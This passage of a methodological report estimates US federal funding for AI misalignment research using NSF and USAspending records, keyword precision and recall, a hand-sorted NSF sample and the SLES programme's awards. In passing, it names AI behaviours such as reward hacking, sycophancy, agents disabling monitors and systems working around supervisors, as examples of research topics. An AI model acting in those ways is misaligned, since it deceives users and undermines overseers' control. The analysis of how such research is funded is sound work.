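| USAspending | A federal grant, contract or loan, or a change to one | Recipient's name, industry and product descriptions, a short award description | Abstracts, classified contracts, many other transactions, small subawards |
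| Grants.gov | A notice inviting applications | A summary, and the full notice if the agency attached it | Who won the money and how much |
| Dimensions | A grant from any of dozens of funders, with a research field that software assigned | Title and description | Whatever the public sources left out |

NSF Award Search has the most informative records. Its simple search covers every field at once, and its advanced search covers one field at a time. The full proposals are not public because they are the submitting organisations' confidential intellectual property, according to NSF's *Award Search Overview*. Outsiders can therefore read only about a page on each project, and that page may not mention a secondary interest in misalignment. This matters less for awards that would pass the aim test, since researchers normally state their main goal in the abstract.

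USAspending covers far more agencies but has much less text per award. An older copy of the site's source code, on Code Climate, shows that the keyword filter also matches the recipient's name, so a search for "safety" can return any contractor with "Safety" in its name. Award descriptions are supposed to be in plain language, but some agencies submit administrative codes or nothing meaningful, according to the site's guide, *About the Data* (2025). For *Tracking Taxpayer Dollars*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reviewed 2.4 million transactions and found that just under 97% used duplicate descriptions. The rate is probably lower for research grants, because the figure includes loans and direct payments, which almost never had a unique description.

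The site also has gaps in coverage. Agencies must report awards of $25,000 or more, but 25 executive agencies reported nothing in FY2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tracking Federal Awards* (2025). *Subpart 4.6* of the procurement rules requires agencies to publish only "unclassified" award data, and FindLaw's version exempts contract actions whose details would be classified. The Pentagon's contracts appear after a 90-day delay, so an FY2026 total calculated in early October 2026 will miss nearly all of the Pentagon's contracts from the last quarter.

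Subawards, the portions of a grant that a recipient passes on to other organisations, are the least reliable part of the data. Recipients must report those of $30,000 or more. For *Federal Spending Transparency* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, tested about 6 million grant subaward records and judged 26% of the records unrelated to COVID-19 to be likely duplicates. This was partly because recipients re-reported all their earlier subawards each time they added a new one. A reporting portal that opened in March 2025 has checks that should prevent this, but the old records remain.

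Missing subawards usually do not lower a total, because the money is already in the main award. They matter if misalignment appears only in the subaward's description. For example, a $20 million award might be listed as "management of an AI consortium" while one member spends $1 million of it on detecting deception. Consortia often receive their money through other transaction agreements, and GAO noted in 2026 that agencies still don't report these consistently.

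Grants.gov shows what agencies asked for rather than what they paid for. It is useful for finding a programme that sought misalignment research, whose awards the estimator can then look up elsewhere. But agencies can usually choose whether to upload the full notice, and many only link to their own websites, as Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, point out. ("NOFO" stands for notice of funding opportunity.)

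Digital Science, a research information company, builds its Dimensions database from grant records on public sites. Its software identifies the funders and recipients and assigns each grant to a field of research, so users can search a whole field without guessing which words applicants used. However, Bateyko and Levy warn that most commercial databases appear to rely on the same incomplete federal records. Subscription fees and undisclosed sources also make results from these databases harder to replicate.

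### Two large studies of AI funding

To study how agencies encourage or restrict grant recipients' use of AI, Bateyko and Levy downloaded notices from Grants.gov and matched 40,514 complete ones, dated 2009 to 2024, to the site's summary records. They searched the full text for 13 terms from the White House's definitions of AI, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", and found 633 notices. After reading the matching passages, they discarded irrelevant notices, such as those that mentioned machine learning only in a boilerplate appendix, and kept 407. Only 64% (calculated) of the raw search results were therefore relevant, even for a topic as broad as AI.

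Only 124 of the 407 notices were for research on AI or its applications. Another 60 were for working tools, 108 for education and training, and 6 for promoting business partnerships. The remaining 109 mentioned AI only as a possible way to reach another goal, such as identifying cases of spina bifida.

Bateyko and Levy then checked whether anyone could have found these opportunities in shorter records. Of the 407 summaries on Grants.gov, only 68 (17%) contained any of the 13 terms. They also searched the 31,508 USAspending transactions that matched the 55 programme codes attached to the FY2024 notices. Under 19 of the codes, about a third, no transaction mentioned AI. An audit based on summaries or spending records would therefore have missed many programmes that invited AI work. This does not prove that there was hidden AI spending. Bateyko and Levy note that a recipient may never have used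 AI, and that clerical errors can put several notices under one code.

The 17% figure is a reason for caution about short texts in general. It probably overstates the problem for NSF abstracts, because each describes a single project, whereas a funding notice may mention AI once among dozens of permitted activities. The study doesn't cover NSF or NIH, probably because both run their own sites for notices. Bateyko and Levy deliberately excluded defence and intelligence agencies.

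Schoeberl and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified AI grants by software classification rather than by keyword. From 235,692 competitive grants by 45 federal agencies in the Dimensions database, they counted those the software had placed in the field "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". This gave 19,459 grants, or about 3,200 a year. In each year from 2017 to 2022, these made up 8 to 9% of all grants and about 8% of grant money.

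| Agency | AI grants, January 2017 to May 2023 | Share of the agency's own grants |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | 8,800 | 13% |
| Navy | 2,300 | 28% |
| NIH | 2,000 | 2% |

These three agencies, which made about two thirds of the AI grants (calculated), are missing from Bateyko and Levy's data. This may be why the studies suggest different trends. Bateyko and Levy found interest in AI spreading to more agencies after 2018, while Schoeberl and Dohmen found that the number of grants stayed flat. Both can be true if smaller agencies began to mention AI while the largest funders kept making about as many AI grants as before.

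To check the data, the Georgetown team read the titles and descriptions of 200 randomly chosen grants and judged the software's labels reliable enough for their purpose. At the 8% rate they found, though, a sample of that size would include only about 17 AI grants. If we assume that 1% of AI grants concerned misalignment, the sample would most likely contain none. The check therefore supports the count of AI grants, but one of the same size would reveal little about the accuracy of a label for a much rarer topic. Schoeberl and Dohmen did not divide AI into topics but recommended that others do so.

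### Running a search for misalignment awards

In NSF Award Search, quotation marks restrict a search to an exact phrase, and an asterisk stands for any ending, so "misalign*" finds both "misaligned" and "misalignment". The operators AND, OR and NOT work only in capitals, and the site ignores a lowercase "and" as a common word. Search terms are otherwise not case-sensitive, so "AI*" would also return awards about air and aid.

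Any single term will produce errors of both kinds. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Term | Irrelevant award that it finds | Relevant award that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| alignment | Software that lines up DNA sequences to compare them; a method for positioning lasers and lenses | Tests of whether chatbots flatter their users, described as research on "sycophancy" |
| safety | A traffic model whose abstract promises safer roads in its last sentence | Research on AI agents that disable their monitors, described as "oversight" |
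| trustworthy | A medical classifier that doctors can rely on | Research on systems that earn rewards in ways their designers did not want, described as "reward hacking" |

Requiring a second word from the right field, as in "alignment AND agents", is a safer way to exclude genetics awards than adding "NOT genome". The latter would also remove an AI alignment project that uses genome research as a test case. Running several narrow searches is also safer than running one broad one. The estimator can test the terms on awards already known to be relevant, but should set some of them aside while choosing the terms. Otherwise, the test will overstate how well the search finds relevant awards.

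NSF's award search site counts and exports results accurately only up to 3,000. For broader searches, NSF offers files containing all the awards of a fiscal year, which an estimator can search on their own computer. Keeping a dated copy of the files also lets others check the result, since the records change when an agency ends an award early.

Next, the estimator removes duplicates. When several universities work on one project, NSF often gives each its own award, with the same title beginning "Collaborative Research" and much the same abstract. For example, three universities with $400,000 each make one project worth $1.2 million. If the estimator keeps only one of the three records, the total is $800,000 too low. Counting three projects and multiplying by an average project size of $1.2 million makes the total three times too high. Grouping the records as one project and adding up their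 dollars avoids both errors.

Combining databases produces other duplicates. NSF's awards also appear on USAspending, so the estimator has to match them by award number. USAspending's transaction files have a separate row for the original award and each later amendment. According to the *Federal Spending Guide* (2023), one column gives the amount of each transaction and another gives the total obligated to the award. Adding up the second column would count the same money again for every amendment. The site's summary files avoid this by giving each award one row.

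The last step before calculating spending is to read the abstracts and apply the chosen test of what counts. Keyword matches in standard closing paragraphs should not count, because those paragraphs contain nothing specific to the project. Ideally, two people should read each abstract, since the previous section showed how much readers can differ even when applying the same rule.

### From hits to annual spending

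Precision is the share of hits that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant awards that the search found. Together they convert a number of hits into an estimate of the true number of awards:

true awards = hits × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a search returns 60 awards of $500,000 each over three years, with 25% precision and 50% recall (all assumed values).

| Stage | Awards | Amount |
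|---|---|---|
| Raw hits | 60 | $30 million |
| Relevant awards among the hits | 15 | $7.5 million |
| All relevant awards, including those the search missed | 30 | $15 million |
| The same awards, spread over three years | 30 | $5 million a year |

Reporting the raw hits as one year's spending would give a figure six times too high. The search errors double it, because the raw list has 60 awards and the true number is 30, and treating three years of money as one year's then triples it.

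Irrelevant awards inflate the total, while missed awards reduce it. If precision and recall were both 50%, the formula would give 60 awards, so the raw count would be right by accident even though half the awards on the list were wrong. A plausible total is therefore not evidence that the search worked.

Recall causes most of the uncertainty. The estimator can measure precision by reading all 60 abstracts, but cannot read awards that the search missed. If recall were 25% instead of 50%, the estimate would double to $10 million a year. At 75% recall, the estimate would fall to about $3.3 million. One way to measure recall is to check how many awards the search returns from a set that someone else identified without using keywords. A hand-sorted sample of all NSF awards, like the one in the next section, can work if it contains enough relevant awards.

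The $5 million estimate also depends on which years the search covers. It is right on average if the 30 awards all started within three years, or ten a year. If they started over six years, or five a year, the average falls to $2.5 million. Searching a database back to 1989 and dividing by the length of one grant would therefore overstate current spending.

The formula also relies on missed awards being about the same size as found ones. One missed research centre with $20 million over five years would add $4 million a year, nearly doubling the $5 million. It makes sense to look for large awards by hand, for instance by sorting all AI awards by amount and reading the top 100, and to correct for recall only among the rest.

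### What two searches both missed

If no independent list exists, comparing the results of two separate searches can give an estimate of recall. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second.

Suppose that one search finds 40 relevant awards and another finds 30, and that 15 awards are on both lists. The second search found 15 of the first search's 40, or 37.5%. If it found the same share of all relevant awards, its 30 awards are 37.5% of the total, which must be 80:

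total = 40 × 30 ÷ 15 = 80

The two lists contain 55 different awards, so an estimated total of 80 means that both searches missed about 25. The first search found 15 of the second search's 30 awards, so its estimated recall is 50%. The estimated total is rough because these numbers are small. It would be 60 if the lists had 20 awards in common and 120 if they had 10. A standard variant of the method that corrects for small samples gives about 78, with a 95% range of roughly 58 to 99 (calculated).

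The calculation works only if finding an award in one search makes it neither more nor less likely to appear in the other. Two keyword searches usually violate this condition because they share words. Suppose that 80 awards are relevant, but 30 of them never use the word "alignment", and both searches depend on it. The searches can then find only the other 50. If one search finds 40 of these, the other finds 30, and they otherwise overlap by chance, they will have 40 × 30 ÷ 50 = 24 awards in common, and the formula will give 50. The estimate omits the 30 awards that use other words, even though the large overlap makes the search look thorough.

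The formula overestimates the total if the two searches cover different fields. If one covers mainly computer science and the other mainly engineering, they may share only 8 awards, and the formula gives 150.

It helps to make the second search as different as possible from the first. NSF labels awards with codes for the programmes that funded them, and says that searching by an exact programme name or code gives the most accurate results. An estimator could therefore compare a keyword search with a reading of every award under certain codes. An estimator could also start from published misalignment papers and look up the grants they acknowledge. This list would miss projects that have not yet published, but those omissions would have little to do with the words in the projects' abstracts.

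Both lists must also contain only relevant awards. If 10 of the first search's 40 awards were irrelevant and none of the 15 shared ones were, the corrected estimate would be 30 × 30 ÷ 15 = 60 instead of 80. A reader who judges relevance too generously could therefore raise the estimate by a third.

### When official vocabulary changes

A keyword search that works well in one year may work badly two years later, because applicants tend to borrow the wording of the agencies they apply to, and that wording changes. NIST's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and a year later its name changed again to include "Super Intelligence". Since 2025, officials have also generally moved from "safety" towards "security". It is unclear how much these changes have affected the wording of award abstracts, but even a partial shift can distort a comparison between years.

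Suppose agencies make 20 misalignment awards every year. In 2024, 15 of the abstracts contain the phrase "AI safety", and in 2026 only 8 do, because more applicants write "AI security" or "super intelligence" instead. A search for "AI safety" would show a fall of 47%, although the number of awards has not changed.

Adding "AI security" to the search terms also brings in research on protecting models from theft and on defending computer networks with AI. If an estimator adds the phrase from 2026 onwards without reading the new matches, the series will show a false rise instead of a false fall. An exact-phrase search for "super intelligence" may miss abstracts that spell it as one word.

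The solution is to search every year with the full list of old and new terms, read the matches, and estimate recall separately for each year. In the example, recall is 75% in 2024 and 40% in 2026. Dividing by recall gives 15 ÷ 0.75 = 20 and 8 ÷ 0.40 = 20, the correct, flat result. This requires a known set of relevant awards from each year, so it takes more work than a single correction for the whole period.

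Bateyko and Levy faced a milder form of this problem in their 16 years of notices. Their list left out "big data", which they thought agencies might have used for similar technologies in earlier years. Leaving out "large language model" mattered less, because notices that used the phrase often contained "artificial intelligence" as well. General terms can therefore protect a search against changes in specialist vocabulary, but less so if "super intelligence" starts to replace "artificial intelligence" itself.

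## A hand-sorted sample of NSF awards, 2018 to 2022

Another way to estimate research spending is to read a random sample of awards and scale up the results. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy organisation, used this method in *Trust Issues* (2023) to estimate how much of the AI funding from CISE, NSF's computer science directorate, goes to "trustworthy AI", including through general programmes. NSF had not published a figure. By the Federation's count, programmes devoted to trustworthy AI received around $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million a year that NSF spent on AI research.

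### Search, sample and sort

The analysts searched NSF's Award Search for CISE awards using nine terms: "AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "ML", "computer vision", "natural language processing", "NLP", "reinforcement learning" and "RL". They searched each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022 separately and included awards that had already ended. Each search returned about 1,000 awards. Many were unrelated to AI, partly because some terms have other meanings ("ML" is also a family of programming languages). The analysts had chosen recall over precision and planned to remove irrelevant awards by hand. They believed the search had found nearly every AI award at CISE. It would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "neural networks", but such abstracts are probably rare.

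The analysts then gave each award a random number and kept the 100 lowest in each year, which left 500 of about 5,000 awards. They read each award's title and abstract and assigned it a primary research direction based on its stated goals, a method close to the aim test. They based the four trustworthy AI directions mostly on a NIST definition.

| Category | What the analysts put in it | Share of CISE's AI funds |
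|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Research that makes AI systems more competent, and shared resources such as university computing clusters | 85–90% together with applications (calculated) |
| Applications | Existing AI methods used on another subject, such as rainfall and temperature records | Included above |
| Robustness/safety | Systems that stay reliable when inputs are unfamiliar or adversarial | About 6% |
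| Interpretability | Ways to explain a model's decisions, and models that are easier to explain | About 2% |
| Fairness | Models with less racial, gender or other bias | About 2% |
| Privacy | Models that learn without exposing private data | Under 1% in 2018, 5% or 6% in 2022 |
| Other | Awards that are not about AI | Removed |

The analysts gave some awards a second or third direction. For example, if a project aimed to beat a benchmark score with a method that was easier to interpret, they put it under capabilities first and interpretability second.

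Reading the abstracts also let the analysts make distinctions that a keyword search would miss. For example, many applicants described plans to include researchers from underrepresented groups. The analysts did not count these plans as fairness research, because the plans concern the research team, not a model's behaviour.

### What the sample showed

In most years, 10 to 15% of CISE's AI funds went to awards whose primary aim was one of the four trustworthy AI directions. Over all five years, about 18% went to awards with one of these directions as at least a partial aim. The 18% appears to include the full amount of every such award, even if trustworthiness was only its third aim. The analysts saw no trend in the total, or in robustness, interpretability or fairness.

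The study reports a rise in privacy research but gives two sets of figures for it. In the summary, privacy's share goes from 0.1% to about 5%. In the body, it goes from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. The starting figures are compatible, but the final figures of about 5% and over 6% are not.

A single award could explain the difference. If 50 of the 100 awards sampled for a year concerned AI and averaged $500,000, that year's sample contains $25 million of AI research. One percentage point is then $250,000, and 0.1% is $25,000, roughly what a small workshop might cost. One award out of 100 is already 1% of the number of awards, so the 0.1% must be a share of dollars unless it is a misprint. If it is a share of dollars, the upward trend in privacy starts from one very small award.

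The privacy figures are also hard to reconcile with a flat total. If privacy rose by five points while the other three directions stayed at 6%, 2% and 2%, the total would have risen from about 10% to about 15%. Either the other directions shrank, or the yearly figures are too noisy to show a rise of that size. Noise is a likely explanation because each figure is based on few awards.

### Sampling error

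The analysts chose 100 awards a year because they could sort that many by hand, and they did not expect a larger sample to change the proportions much. That expectation is reasonable for capabilities and applications but not for the small categories. If all 500 awards concerned AI, a 2% share would be 10 awards, and the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true shares consistent with the sample, would run from 1.1% to 3.6%.

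But the analysts removed the awards that were not about AI, which may have been half of the sample. Two outside counts allow a rough check. GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* gives 500 for the whole agency in one year, and the Georgetown classification by Schoeberl and Dohmen works out to about 1,370 NSF grants a year. CISE has about half of NSF's AI budget. If it also makes half of the AI awards, it made between 250 and 690 a year, or 25% to 69% of the search results, so one half is a reasonable middle value.

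| Assumption about the sample | Interval for a 2% share | Interval for a 6% share |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 awards concern AI | 1.1% to 3.6% | 4.2% to 8.4% |
| 250 awards concern AI | 0.9% to 4.6% | 3.7% to 9.7% |
| 250 awards concern AI, and their sizes vary widely | 0.6% to 6.2% | 3.0% to 11.6% |

All of these intervals are calculated. The first two rows treat all awards as the same size, but the study reports shares of money. When awards differ in size, the largest have the most influence on the result, so the sample is only as informative as a smaller sample of equal awards. A standard approximation for the size of that smaller sample is the number of awards divided by 1 + c², where c is the standard deviation of award sizes divided by their mean. The third row assumes that c is 1, so 250 awards are as informative as 125 equal ones.

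The National AI Research Institutes could distort the result even more. NSF funded 14 of them in FY2020 and FY2021, with themes that included trustworthy AI. In its FY2023 budget request, it expected each institute to receive up to $20 million over five years. One $20 million institute added to a sample of 250 ordinary awards averaging $500,000 would make up 14% of the money (calculated). Each award in the search results had only about a one in ten chance of entering the sample, so a large institute for trustworthy AI would most likely be missing from the estimate. If it were included, it would roughly double the trustworthy share. As with a keyword search, reading the largest awards separately would help.

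Single years are less reliable than the five-year averages. With 50 AI awards a year, a 2% share is one award, so the study could have detected steady growth in interpretability only if it was very large. Even a true rise in the total share from 10% to 15% between two years would produce a statistically significant difference only about one time in five, assuming 100 AI awards in each year's sample. Privacy may have grown, but if 1 award in 100 concerned privacy in 2018 and 6 in 100 did in 2022, a gap at least that wide would appear by chance about one time in eight. A rise that continued over several years would be better evidence of growth than a comparison of the first and last years.

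Sorting mistakes add further error, and they matter most for rare categories. In a sample with 5 interpretability awards and 245 others, wrongly sorting 1% of the others into interpretability would add two or three awards and raise its share from 2% to about 3%. The study gives no figure for how often two people sorting the awards agreed. The analysts describe many of their choices as judgement calls and ask readers to treat the results cautiously. They published the sampled awards with their categories, so anyone who disagrees can sort the list again.

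### Converting the shares to dollars

The study reports percentages but not dollar amounts. Anyone estimating spending has to multiply the percentages by a total for AI research, and the result can more than double depending on which total they use.

| Base | AI research ($M) | Interpretability, 2% ($M) | Robustness, 6% ($M) | All trustworthy AI, 10–15% ($M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of NSF, as the study cites it | About 800 | 16 | 48 | 80–120 |
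| All of NSF, FY2021 actual | 701.78 | 14.0 | 42.1 | 70–105 |
| CISE, FY2021 actual | 344.00 | 6.9 | 20.6 | 34–52 |
| CISE, FY2024 current plan | 342.18 | 6.8 | 20.5 | 34–51 |

The analysts sampled only CISE awards, so their method supports only the CISE base. Multiplying by $800 million assumes that physicists, engineers and biologists divide their AI money in the same proportions as computer scientists, which is probably wrong because more of their AI projects use AI to study something else. The NSF total for FY2021 would stay at $7 million if the other directorates funded no interpretability research, and would be $14 million if they funded it at CISE's rate.

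The FY2021 figure for CISE is better than the FY2024 one because it falls within the study's period. The two hardly differ, though, so using the later figure as the base adds almost no error. The sampling error is much larger. Applying the widest interval for interpretability in the earlier table to $344 million gives a range of $2 million to $21 million a year.

Even the CISE base is not an exact match, because NSF managers and the analysts may have counted different awards as AI. An estimator could use the dollar amounts in the award records instead of the official total. The sample contains about one in ten of the awards that the search returned, so the total for any category is about ten times the amount in the sample. For example, two interpretability awards of $400,000 each in one year's sample would give an estimate of $8 million in awards for that year. The intervals would be just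 as wide, but the result would no longer depend on what NSF labels as AI.

### Why the study cannot give a misalignment figure

The study has no category for misalignment, and neither of the two closest categories can substitute for one. The Federation of American Scientists defines robustness research as work on how systems cope with unfamiliar or adversarial inputs. Its example is a project on training data that helps a vision model learn lasting patterns instead of accidental ones. That project addresses accuracy, so most projects like it do not count under the aim test. The category also covers research that identifies potential risks and failure modes, which could include work on misalignment, but the study does not publish a separate share for it.

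The example for interpretability is a project that finds which features of a résumé raise or lower its score from a ranking algorithm. This might help an employer notice that the algorithm penalises gaps in employment, but it has little to do with whether a capable system is pursuing goals that nobody intended. A project that looked for signs of deception inside a language model would also be classed as interpretability.

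Together, the two categories come to 8%, or about $28 million a year at CISE. This looks like a generous upper limit on misalignment research, but some of that research could be in other categories. For example, a reader might reasonably file a project on teaching robots to infer what people want from the corrections they give under capabilities, if the abstract is mostly about improving the robot's performance. If the capabilities share were more than 50%, for instance, a few such awards would be enough to add noticeably to the total.

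An estimator could multiply the 8% by a guess at the fraction that concerns misalignment. A guess of one tenth gives $2.8 million a year, and a guess of one half gives $14 million. The published shares give no basis for choosing between the two.

Sorting the 500 awards again with a misalignment category would be more principled, but the sample is probably too small. If 0.5% of AI awards concerned misalignment (an assumed value), 250 AI awards would contain one or two on average, with a 29% chance of containing none. Even if none were found, the true share could be as high as about 1.2%, or $4 million a year at CISE.

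### Awards since 2023

All the awards in the study date from before October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so no applicant was responding to it. Interest in the goals and behaviour of large language models has grown a great deal since then, so the share of AI awards that concern misalignment has probably risen. The Federation of American Scientists urged NSF to concentrate on making large models such as GPT-4 more trustworthy.

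NSF's priorities have also changed. In the FY2023 request, NSF listed fairness, ethics, accountability, transparency, explainability, safety, security and robustness as part of its basic AI research. The corresponding passage in the FY2026 request mentions explainability and robustness but not fairness, ethics or safety. NSF is making fewer awards too. AAU, an association of research universities, cites Grant Witness's count of about 8,650 NSF awards in FY2025, compared with an average of about 11,380 a year from FY2021 to FY2024. The 2018 to 2022 shares would still hold only if the cuts fell evenly on all topics.

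No later study appears to have repeated the Federation's method on awards since 2023, though the records needed to do so are available. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), on how such models affect federal research funding, analyses public NSF awards with start dates from 2023 to 2025 and repeats its main tests for each directorate, including CISE. In July 2025, the National Science Board, which governs NSF, identified AI awards in the agency's database with the single keyword "Artificial Intelligence". This is simpler than the Federation's nine-term search but would miss any abstract that mentions only machine learning, so the two sets of awards are not comparable.

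Anyone who repeats the study will also have to consider whether the style of abstracts has changed. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) examined 221,425 funded abstracts from NSF, NIH and the UK's main research funder for words and phrases language models tend to overuse. If chatbots added phrases such as "robust and trustworthy" to abstracts, readers might sort more awards into those categories even though the research had not changed. One safeguard would be to mix old and new abstracts and hide their dates from the readers.

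A new study aimed at misalignment would also need a different sample. To estimate a 0.5% share to within 0.25 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a reader would need about 3,100 AI awards, or about six years' worth if CISE makes 500 a year. Dividing the search results into two groups would take much less work. If 60 of a year's 1,000 results contain words linked to misalignment, a reader could check all 60 and a random 200 of the other 940. Each relevant award among the 200 would then count as 4.7 awards in the estimate. Finding relevant awards that don't use the expected words would still depend on chance, but the reader would check every award in the group where relevant ones are most likely to be.

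## NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

An estimator can avoid both searching and sampling by picking a programme that an agency created for safety research and adding up its awards. The clearest candidate at NSF is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), which NSF ran in partnership with Good Ventures, a foundation, and Open Philanthropy, a grant recommender whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI. A "learning-enabled" system, such as a self-driving car with learned vision software, uses machine learning in at least one part. NSF planned to invest $20 million, half in FY2023 and half in FY2024, according to its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023).

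NSF expected to make about nine awards a year in two sizes. "Foundation" projects could cost up to $800,000 over three years. "Synergy" projects could cost up to $1.5 million over four years and had to include experiments on a real system. Each deadline allowed for up to five foundation and four synergy awards, which would total $10 million at their maximum sizes.

### What NSF asked for

NSF listed the behaviours it wanted researchers to prevent. Most were failures of skill, such as prediction errors, crashes and unjustified confidence about unfamiliar data, but the last was "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is very close to the definition of misalignment. NSF also wanted systems to be resilient to "unknown unknowns", so it sought better ways to monitor deployed systems for anomalous behaviour. It added that researchers might sometimes need to reverse-engineer a model's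 internal logic to find behaviour that outside testing would miss.

These topics were optional, but every applicant had to state a precise safety property, list the assumptions under which it holds, and show by rigorous testing or proof that the system has it. These requirements are much easier to meet for a drone that must not hit the ceiling than for a chatbot that must not pursue the wrong goal, because an engineer can write the drone's property as a set of allowed positions.

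The conditions probably influenced who applied. Most of the funded investigators came from control theory, formal methods or cyber-physical systems (computers that run physical machinery), according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025). NSF officials also described the aim in engineering terms. Michael Littman, an NSF division director, told Federal News Network that the question was how to build software that remains safe as it adapts to new data. GovCIO Media reported that he also drew a comparison with the safety culture of civil engineering.

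NSF excluded two kinds of project that often inflate safety spending totals: research on securing systems against adversaries, and proposals that would improve safety mainly by raising scores on standard tasks. The second exclusion addresses the problem that Ren and colleagues later measured in safety benchmarks.

### The 2023 awards

NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects in the first round, slightly more than planned. That is about $1 million per project and about 1.4% of the $800 million or more that NSF spent on AI in FY2023 (our calculations). NSF gave a title and a short summary for each project but not the amount of each award.

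Other records supply some of the missing amounts. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists $750,000 for a project shared by three universities. This is probably only Arizona State's share, because the grant runs for four years. Only synergy projects could run that long, and their total budgets had to exceed $800,000. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) gives the size category of two projects at the University of Pennsylvania. FindGrants, a commercial site that copies grant records, lists up to $400,000 for an award whose abstract matches the Nebraska and Augusta project.

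The table sorts the projects into three groups. "Misalignment" projects pass the aim test. "Adjacent" projects have another aim, but their methods for monitoring, constraining or checking a learned system might also help with one that has the wrong goals. "Other" projects aim to make a particular kind of machine more reliable.

| Project | Recipients | Known amount | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Theoretical Lens on Generative AI Safety: Near and Long Term | Harvard | Not listed | Misalignment (borderline) |
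| Verifying and Enforcing Safety Constraints in AI-based Sequential Generation | UCLA, Illinois | Not listed | Adjacent (borderline) |
| Vision-Based Maximally-Symbolic Safety Supervisor | Princeton | Not listed | Adjacent (borderline) |
| Guaranteed Tubes for Safe Learning across Autonomy Architectures | Illinois, South Carolina | Not listed | Adjacent (borderline) |
| Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild | Wisconsin–Madison | Not listed | Adjacent |
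| Safe Distributional-Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Systems | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | $750,000 at Arizona State | Adjacent |
| Specification-guided Perception-enabled Conformal Safe Reinforcement Learning | Pennsylvania | Synergy: $800,001 to $1.5 million | Adjacent |
| Bridging offline design and online adaptation | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Foundation: up to $800,000 | Adjacent |
| Safety under Distributional Shift in Learning-Enabled Power Systems | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Not listed | Other |
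| CRASH (stress tests for self-driving software) | Virginia | Not listed | Other |
| Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Up to $400,000 in one record | Other |

The Harvard researchers want mathematical assurance that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. This could mean preventing misalignment, as the words "long term" in the title suggest, but it could also cover ordinary errors. At a 2025 meeting of the programme's grantees, Hanlin Zhang of Harvard spoke about the impossibility of strong watermarking. Watermarks identify text or images as AI-made, so they have little to do with a system's goals. The award may therefore pay for several kinds of safety research.

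The UCLA and Illinois project mainly works on algorithms that check whether a generative model stays within set constraints. These could help an operator whose model had the wrong goals, so the project is adjacent to misalignment research. A keyword search for "align" would return it, but its summary mentions aligning AI systems with human values only in a list of benefits that also includes preventing bias and building public trust.

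The Princeton project and the Illinois and South Carolina project look most like AI control, because both designs keep a system safe without trusting its main component. Princeton's supervisor watches a robot's actions and intervenes if they become dangerous. The Illinois and South Carolina project builds on the "simplex" design from control engineering, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one becomes unsafe. But the summaries concern home robots, cars and unexpected obstacles, and neither mentions that a system might work around its supervisor, which an AI control researcher would treat as the central problem.

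The remaining projects are easier to classify. Projects on detecting unfamiliar inputs, as at Wisconsin, and on reinforcement learning under safety constraints, as at Michigan and Pennsylvania, usually fail the aim test but partly pass the use test. The full abstract of the Nebraska and Augusta project describes protecting vehicles from accidental failures such as collisions, with tests on small-scale autonomous cars.

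### The 2024 awards

The deadline for the second round was January 2024. NSF planned to spend another $10 million, but there appears to be no published total for the actual awards. The programme of the grantees' meeting, the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, lists 21 SLES investigators who gave short talks. Twelve match projects from the first round. The other nine match none, so NSF presumably funded them in 2024. A tenth award probably went to Xi Peng of the University of Delaware, who presented a poster at the meeting and leads a vehicle project that his laboratory describes in DEEP-REAL's *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*.

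| Project, or talk title where marked | Recipients | Known amount | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, Improving, and Certifying Safe Foundation Models | Illinois | $800,000 | Adjacent (borderline) |
| Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches | Georgia Tech, Cornell | $400,000 at Georgia Tech | Adjacent (borderline) |
| Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place | New Hampshire | $1,499,417 | Unsorted |
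| Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles | George Mason, Purdue | Not listed | Other |
| Safe learning for autonomous vehicles | Delaware | Not listed | Other |
| High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning (talk) | Utah | Not listed | Unsorted |
| No Bad Surprises: Aligning Agent and Human Norms (talk) | Oregon State | Not listed | Unsorted |
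| A Neurosymbolic Approach for Safe Multi-Agent Systems (talk) | Southern California | Not listed | Unsorted |
| NetSafe: safe graph neural networks (talk) | Illinois | Not listed | Unsorted |
| Long-Term Safety for Human-AI Ecosystem (talk) | Ohio State | Not listed | Unsorted |

The three amounts total about $2.7 million and come from *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024), Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* and the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*.

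Adams lists three aims for the Illinois project, one of which is called "Alignment Safety". The researchers define it as matching a language model's answers to users' objectives, particularly by avoiding false or misleading information. The other aims are coping with unfamiliar inputs and giving consistent answers. Most of this concerns factual reliability, so the project is classed as adjacent. A reader who accepted the "alignment" label could treat alignment as a co-equal goal and count half of the award, $400,000, or use full counting and include all $800,000.

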